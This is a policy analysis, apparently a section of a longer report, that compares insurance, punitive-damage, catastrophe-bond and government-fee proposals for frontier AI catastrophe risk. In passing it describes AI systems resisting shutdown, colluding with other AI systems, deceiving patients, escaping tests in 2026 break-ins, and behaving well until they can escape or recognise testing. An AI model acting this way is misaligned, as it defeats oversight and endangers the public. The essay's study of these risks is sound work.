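No industry matches frontier AI in every respect, but each case resembles some part of it.

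| Case | Closest match in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries at work | Agents that exceed their permissions without doing much harm | Luck decides how badly a worker falls, but a misaligned system might choose its moment |
| Texas City | A frontier developer that judges its safety by customers' complaints | BP's engineers could have measured the real danger with working instruments |
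| Fuel tanks | Physical and computer security around a model's weights | Tanks rust over decades, while attackers' methods change every year |
| Nuclear power | A few frontier developers with one specialist insurer | A public regulator can shut down a reactor |
| Terrorism | Mass-casualty misuse | An attacker can use an AI model from anywhere |
| Cyber insurance | Thousands of businesses that deploy AI | Many AI losses are accidents rather than attacks |

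Cyber insurance is the best guide to what most AI policyholders can expect. A travel company with an AI booking agent will probably fill in a form, pay a premium based on the company's size and hear little from its insurer until it makes a claim. An audit like AIUC's is more thorough than a questionnaire, but competition may still favor insurers that require less of their customers.

Frontier developers are more like nuclear utilities. They are few, and each could buy a policy large enough to justify a team of specialists. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. A developer with $300 million of cover might therefore get real inspections, which makes Schwarcz and Wolff's account of questionnaires less relevant, though their doubts about data and expertise still apply.

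Nuclear insurers also have two advantages that AI insurers lack. Reactor inspectors can rely on decades of experience with similar machines, whereas AI models change within months. Nuclear insurers also work alongside a strong public regulator, and Chen and colleagues found that in China, insurance did less harm where supervision was strict. Frontier developers face no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so their insurers would have to do more of the safety oversight themselves.

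In several of these industries, the largest improvements came only after a disaster. Utilities began to police one another after Three Mile Island, insurers began to model terrorism seriously after September 11, and cyber insurers tightened their terms after a wave of ransomware attacks. All of these industries survived to apply what they had learned, but nobody can count on an AI catastrophe being small enough to allow that.

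Insurers have occasionally acted before a disaster. In the 1990s many people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Trout notes that insurers excluded the resulting losses and pressed customers to repair their systems. Exclusions could help because customers would have borne the losses themselves and programmers knew how to fix the fault. Neither condition holds for the worst AI risks, where most of the harm would fall on other people and researchers do not yet know how to rule out misalignment.

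## Proposals to make someone pay in advance for catastrophic risk

If a developer causes a $100 billion catastrophe, it may go bankrupt, and an insurer with a $50 million limit will owe only $50 million. Several scholars and think tanks want to charge for the risk before a catastrophe happens, either every year or whenever a smaller accident reveals it.

The table compares five proposals. All of them could apply to mass-casualty misuse, but they differ on loss of control.

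| Proposal | Who pays before a disaster | What someone has to measure | Largest loss it reaches | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Each developer's chance of causing a named catastrophe | $2 billion or more per developer | Only if the law names it |
| Punitive damages | Developers that lose a lawsuit over a smaller harm | The larger risk, and how closely the smaller harm relates to it | As much as the developer can pay | Yes, if the system causes a smaller harm first |
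| Catastrophe bonds | Developers, through yearly payments to investors | Safety practices, and whether a disaster has met set conditions | $350 million to $500 million at first | Only if an escape meets the conditions |
| Government premiums | Developers, through fees to the state | The chance and size of losses that nobody could pay | Any size | Yes |
| Federal backstop | Developers, but only for the first layer of loss | Whether an event counts as an AI catastrophe | Tens of billions from industry, then public money | Only if the legal definition includes it |

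### Two ways to require insurance

Trout compares two laws and rejects the one that would require many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of AI harms. Under this law, insurers could exclude catastrophes, and a company could buy its policy from a captive, an insurance company it owns.

Trout expects insurers to sell this cover readily. Several would compete for the new market, partly to collect claims data, and most would do little to estimate the risk beforehand. If the law let them exclude biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, they almost certainly would. Even if it didn't, catastrophe would be one item in a long policy with a small limit. An industry insider told him that an insurer might at best set up a working group on the subject, and at worst add it to the duties of someone already too busy.

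The largest companies would use their captives. When a developer pays a premium to its own captive, the money stays within the group. An outside insurer might also challenge the optimism of the developer's leaders, but the captive's managers work for them.

Trout prefers a law that applies only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to catastrophes listed in it. Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more from an insurer with a strong financial rating, and could not use a captive insurer. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, the effects of AI agents spreading through the economy, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harms.

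One argument for this law is that developers would have to take an annual charge into account even if they thought a disaster would never happen. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout argued that the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the risks.

Insurers quoted Trout annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit for smaller policies. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue. But Trout expects too few insurers to offer cover much above $500 million, so a law that required $2 billion and did nothing else might stop frontier development altogether. To avoid that, he proposes two ways to create the missing cover.

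One proposal is a mutual insurer owned by the developers. It would return unspent premiums to them, and they would share its losses. If five developers owned equal shares and one caused a $2 billion claim, each would bear $400 million, so each would have a reason to check on the other four. Trout hopes they would lend the mutual their engineers, who understand the models better than any insurer does. Secrecy could make this difficult because the mutual's owners would be rivals. Anthropic redacted evidence from a METR report because the evidence could help its rivals.

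If the developers refused to cooperate, the government could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool whose members share a risk that none of them wants to insure alone. Trout expects this to cost developers more than a mutual and to prevent fewer accidents, so he would use it as a threat. Either the mutual or the association would probably have a monopoly, so it could pay for safety research without a competitor using the results to poach its customers.

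Even with the $2 billion limit, a policy could give a developer a strong incentive to reduce catastrophic risk, because insurers may charge much more than their expected payout for a risk they understand poorly. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The insurer's expected payout is $2 million a year, so halving the risk saves the insurer only $1 million, while society saves $50 million. But if the insurer charged $200 million and offered half off for halving the risk, the developer would save $100 million, twice as much as society.

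That depends on whether the insurer can tell when a developer has halved its risk. Much of the $200 million would be a charge for uncertainty, and a developer might get a large discount by documenting its safeguards better without improving them.

A policy like this would cover some kinds of loss of control. Victims could claim if an escaped system shut down a power grid, but not if it only copied itself to hidden computers and waited, because there would be no loss to claim for.

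### Punitive damages in smaller cases

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts charge developers for uninsurable risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In its example, an AI system tricks 100 patients into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Each patient would receive $100,000 in ordinary damages and $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer would pay the full expected cost of the catastrophe even though it never happened.

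Many accidents reveal little about larger dangers, so Weil also asks how far preventing the smaller harm would have reduced the larger risk. He measures this as an elasticity. If precautions that halved the harm to patients would also have halved the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they would have cut the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's award:

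punitive damages = N × (victim's ordinary damages ÷ total expected ordinary damages) × (elasticity for this injury ÷ average elasticity)

N is the expected cost of the uninsurable harm, which is $2 billion in the example.

Suppose the same system also gave false answers to 1,000 customers, who lost $10,000 each. The customers' losses would total $10 million, the same as the patients', but preventing false answers would do less to prevent a catastrophe.

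| | Patients | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary damages each | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Elasticity | 1 | 0.25 |
| Punitive damages each | $16 million | $400,000 |
| Punitive damages in total | $1.6 billion | $400 million |

If the developer had eliminated the false answers with a filter that did nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, it would have saved $10 million in ordinary damages but would still owe $2 billion in punitive damages, all to the patients. This largely answers the worry that liability would push companies to fix only small faults. The one exception, which Weil acknowledges, is a company that prevented every accident anyone could sue over. It would pay no punitive damages, even if the risk of catastrophe was as high as before.

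Rare warnings cause a related problem. If the example had no customers and the trial had only a one in ten chance of harming the patients, the expected ordinary damages would be $1 million instead of $10 million. The formula would then award each patient $200 million, or $20 billion in total. That total is right on average, because the developer would pay it only one time in ten. But as warnings get rarer, the bill grows until it exceeds what the developer can pay.

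American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The size of the awards is a harder problem, because in his example they are 200 times the ordinary damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that a ratio of ten or more would rarely be constitutional.

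Weil wants specialists to estimate N by listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate whether the system was capable of it, and how likely it was to do it if it could. The sum would be a minimum, since nobody can list every danger. Jurors would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when deciding to train or deploy the system, not in hindsight. The accident makes the system look more dangerous, but it also makes a catastrophe from it less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it.

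Weil's signs of danger include resisting shutdown and tending to collude with other AI systems, so his proposal applies quite directly to loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face is close to the sort of case he had in mind. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for the cost of cleaning up and asked a jury to add damages for the risk that agents like these would do something much worse.

But a system that behaves well until it can escape for good may never cause a smaller incident that serves as a warning. Weil concedes that his method would work badly if such warnings were unlikely, though in 2024 he saw no strong reason to think they were. The 2026 break-ins support his view, since several models escaped their tests long before they could do catastrophic damage. The break-ins are weaker evidence about a future model that is better at recognizing when it is being tested.

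Under the insurance requirement that Weil also wants, a developer that could not find an affordable policy could deploy its model only if investors put up enough capital to cover the risk. Trout's ban on captives is meant to prevent that kind of self-insurance. A developer with enough capital can at least compensate victims, but it does not have to persuade anyone outside the company that the model is safe.

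### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds, and AI Frontiers proposes the same for AI. Investors might put $100 million into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. If a disaster met conditions set out in advance, known as the trigger, the investors would lose some or all of the $100 million, which would go towards the damage. Otherwise they would get their money back when the bond ended.

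Investors would put up the money for the bonds at the start, so victims would not depend on an insurer staying solvent. The AI Frontiers article assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10% to 14% because the risk is unfamiliar. At 12%, a $100 million bond would pay them $12 million a year against an expected loss of $2 million. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article says this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

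Each developer's coupon would depend partly on its score in a new index of safety practices, based on published measurements and outside audits. At $10 million a year, the coupon would put little financial pressure on developers. If a poor score doubled it, the extra $10 million would cost Anthropic less than three hours' revenue.

The bonds might be more useful for the information they provide than for the pressure they put on developers. If investors demanded a 30% return on one developer's bonds and 10% on another's, the public would learn that people with money at stake considered the first developer riskier. AI Frontiers argues that even a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

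That is possible, but investors might also refuse because they did not understand the bonds. A 12% coupon could mean that investors put the yearly chance of a total loss at 2% and want a large premium for taking the risk, or that they put it at 6% and want a smaller one. They would also want extra because an AI disaster would probably bring down AI shares too. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but then the price of the bonds would partly depend on the cost of those bets.

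The trigger is the hardest part to design. A bond could pay when:

- A court awards damages. This is accurate but may take years.
- Someone measures a particular event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources. This is fast, but the event might not match the harm.
- AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody has to prove which company was responsible, but careful developers share the cost of careless ones.

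Suppose a bond pays if an AI system takes over more than 1,000 outside computers. It would pay nothing if a system took over 900 and shut down a hospital network, but it would pay in full if a system took over 1,100 idle machines and harmed nobody. The developer gains from a payout and may also hold the only records of what happened. AI Frontiers suggests that a measured event could move the money into escrow until a court confirmed liability. That would prevent windfalls, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

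A trigger based on captured computers could respond to a loss of control before anyone died. But investors, like an insurer with a policy limit, can lose only a fixed sum. Nobody would trade bonds after an extinction, so their price can reflect only disasters that the market would survive. AI Frontiers claims that its bonds would also make extinction less likely, but this could be true only if the safety index rewarded precautions that protect against both extinction and survivable disasters.

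### Government premiums and backstops

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes requiring developers to pay the state a yearly fee based on the danger they create, in return for government cover. The state could charge this fee even for the risk of losses that would leave no one to compensate. In that case the fee would work like a pollution tax, making developers pay for a risk they would otherwise impose on others for free.

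Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The fee would be $1 billion a year, and halving the risk would save the developer $500 million a year, equal to the reduction in society's expected losses. Of all these proposals, this one would do the most to address loss of control, because the fee could include the risk of extinction and wouldn't depend on anyone surviving to make a claim.

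The size of the fee depends on the 1 in 10,000 estimate. If the estimate were 1 in a million, the fee would be $10 million, a negligible amount for Anthropic. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $10 billion, nearly a third of the company's annual revenue at the 2026 rate. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own staff, who know the most but would like the fee to be low. To encourage honesty, he would ask each expert to give an estimate and predict what the others will say. The scoring rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, so in theory an honest answer earns the best score.

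This seems unlikely to settle a disagreement between serious experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, since honest answers can be wrong. In his 2025 article, Trout suggests that prediction markets might help the government set premiums, but says they need considerable work. A prediction market also could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

CSIS has a different aim in proposing government cover. It wants more companies to use AI, so it asks Congress to prepare a backstop that would let private insurers sell policies without fearing a ruinous loss. The proposal takes its layers of cover from the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power and its dollar amounts from AIUC's 2026 report. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay the rest.

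In a $100 billion catastrophe with a $20 billion industry fund, taxpayers would pay $79.5 billion. The developers would have paid very little beforehand. In the nuclear version, companies pay into the industry layer only after one of them has an accident. Even so, a developer that might owe $4 billion for a rival's disaster has a reason to care how the rival behaves. In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes a similar arrangement called shared residual liability, in which frontier companies together cover whatever the responsible company cannot pay.

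CSIS argues that the backstop will cost nothing if insurers manage well without it, because it will never pay out. But a promise of public money can make companies less careful even if the government never has to pay. CSIS cites evidence that the federal terrorism programme created moral hazard, and it prefers the nuclear model because industry would pay before taxpayers. Congress could go further by combining the backstop with Trout's fee, so that developers pay in advance for the risk taxpayers take on. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, taxpayers' expected loss would be about $80 million a year.

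CSIS would also wait for better data before putting the backstop into effect, and wants the law to define an AI catastrophe beforehand. It warns of a repeat of what followed the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, when the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled only in January 2024, the day before a hearing at New Jersey's highest court.

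CSIS suggests defining a catastrophe by the type of model failure and the total loss, and naming an official to certify that one has occurred. A law written that way might leave out mass-casualty misuse. If a terrorist gets instructions for making a pathogen from a model that works as its developer intended, lawyers could argue for years over whether the model had failed.

### From survivable disasters to unsurvivable ones

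All these proposals except Trout's government fee charge for disasters small enough to leave someone who can sue and someone who can pay. They can make extinction less likely only if the precautions that help against these smaller disasters also help against extinction, which is much more plausible for some dangers than for others.

| Danger | Smaller disaster that could come first | Would preventing the smaller one help? |
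|---|---|---|
| A user makes a weapon | An attack that kills hundreds | Mostly yes, because the same safeguards stand in the way of both |
| A clumsy AI system escapes | A shutdown of a hospital network | Yes, if the precaution was isolation or monitoring |
| A capable AI system hides its aims | Possibly none | Only if the precautions can also hold a system that is trying to get out |
| People gradually hand over decisions to AI | Many separate business failures | Very little, because each handover may look sensible |

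The argument is strongest for misuse. Someone who releases a pathogen may not know whether it will kill five thousand people or five million, and the developer would use the same filters and account checks to prevent either outcome. An insurer with a $2 billion policy limit would want to stop the attack in both cases.

The argument works less well where insurers can choose between precautions. Suppose a developer with a $2 billion policy has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion disaster and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion one. One safeguard halves the chance of the smaller disaster and does nothing about the larger. Another, which costs the same, cuts both chances by 10%. The first would reduce society's expected losses by $100 million a year and the second by $120 million. But the first would save the insurer $10 million a year and the second only about $2 million,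 so the insurer would choose the first.

Weil recognizes that the cheapest ways to prevent smaller harms may not reduce uninsurable risk as much as they reduce those harms, but said in 2024 that he had no strong reason to expect this. His elasticity test at least allows for that possibility, whereas an ordinary insurance policy pays the same for a hospital shutdown whether or not the cause could have led to something worse.

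Preventing survivable disasters could also make people less safe. Nuclear companies began to police each other only after Three Mile Island. If insurers prevented every modest AI disaster but nobody solved misalignment, governments might never be frightened enough to act. This risk is a reason for insurers to publish what they learn from the disasters they prevent, though not a good reason to allow disasters.

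### Estimates, caps and public rules

Critics of these proposals can fairly object that experts disagree about the risk. Weil replies that any policy against catastrophe depends on some estimate of the risk, even if it is unstated, because without one nobody could judge whether a precaution was worth its cost. Trout adds that a government agency would also struggle to estimate the risk, since most of the expertise is inside AI companies.

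Both are right, but setting a fee requires a much more exact estimate of the risk than setting a condition of cover does. If the risk could be anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the highest fee would be a thousand times the lowest. That favours strict conditions in a mandate like Trout's, with less reliance on discounts.

Trout and Weil disagree about whether the law should limit what a developer can owe. In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed that developers pay for catastrophes even if they had not been careless, but only up to a cap. Premiums for unlimited liability would be prohibitive, and he doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful. He also proposed that victims be able to sue only the developer, so that insurers would not have to set aside money for the same disaster at dozens of deployers.

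He would set the cap well above what developers can pay, which would make it mostly harmless, but lawmakers might choose a much lower one. Suppose Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand, held a $2 billion policy and faced a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. Without a cap, it would expect to lose $98 million a year beyond its insurance. If the law capped liability at the insured $2 billion, it would expect no uninsured loss, and its premium would be its only financial reason to prevent the disaster.

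Weil argues against capping liability for AI as the law does for nuclear power. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so strict rules can replace the incentive that a cap removes, but no regulator could write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. This is a strong argument against a low cap, but a much weaker one against a cap of $200 billion, because hardly any company could pay that much anyway.

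Another worry is that lawmakers who have required insurance will think they have dealt with the problem. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that a similar hope about insurance delayed American rules on reporting cyberattacks by ten years. Trout thinks the worry is justified, but notes that private rules can also prepare the way for public ones, and that they work better when companies fear government intervention. He is less worried that insurers would lobby to weaken liability. One study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had influenced them.

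In another Lawfare article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung treat lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil wants to rely mainly on liability and use regulation to supplement it. He argues that rules can make companies adopt known safeguards, while strict liability also rewards them for finding new ones. That matters a great deal for misalignment, where the known safeguards are inadequate. But unlike a regulator, which can stop a model before its release, a court can award damages only after someone has been harmed.

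Weil also lists harms that lawsuits cannot address. If one company publishes a model, a Chinese laboratory learns from it and catches up, and an American rival then rushes to release a dangerous system, no court would hold the first company liable for the resulting harm. A foreign developer might also ignore an American judgment unless courts in its own country agreed to enforce it. Weil says a treaty with China could help but may not be feasible.

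### Bills and company positions in 2026

No American law appears to require a frontier developer to insure against a catastrophe. Recent laws and draft bills have mostly dealt with information, which insurers would need before they could cover such a risk. CSIS reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A draft bill in Congress by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would introduce federal incident reporting.

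The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the ground that their work is ultra-hazardous. Insurers would have a clearer idea of what their customers might owe. But the accompanying summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the harm as more than any insurer could absorb. Strict liability cannot make a developer pay more than it has, so dealing with the largest risks would also require something like Trout's mandate or Weil's punitive damages.

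In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) said that obeying a federal AI law should not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption in its favour when someone sues under state law. It also wanted states to keep their existing rules on lawsuits. This matters to every proposal above because a developer protected from lawsuits would have much less to insure. In November, Sellers (2026) suggested in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic's position on liability might matter more to insurers than anything else the company was asking for.

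The position could conflict with a popular idea about verification. CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to check AI systems, an idea from Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored its report. Passing a check would have legal consequences, and CSIS points to a 2002 law that gives makers of approved anti-terrorism technology some protection from lawsuits. Insurers would benefit from the checks, but if passing gave frontier developers similar protection, they would have less to fear from lawsuits and so less reason to buy insurance.

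Anthropic has put more of its recent effort into rules that apply before any harm occurs. Weil's essay in Noema mentions that the company's policy team opposed state senator Scott Wiener's California bill on frontier AI in 2024. By October 2026, Anthropic was offering lawmakers in Washington its own safety bill, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026). Later that month, it told California's governor that officials should be able to ask courts to block the release of risky models, according to *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI* (Rozen, 2026).

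*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The evaluators would have "employee-like access", which is far more than insurers have now. If they could share their findings with an insurer in confidence, the insurer could learn how a developer uses its unreleased models, which customer-facing audits miss.

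Amodei also said that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the decision. If the delay eventually costs the company 5% of six weeks' revenue, the loss will be about $190 million. That is nearly the yearly premium for Trout's $2 billion policy at the top of his price range, so an insurer that halved the premium in return for the delay would offset only about half of the loss.
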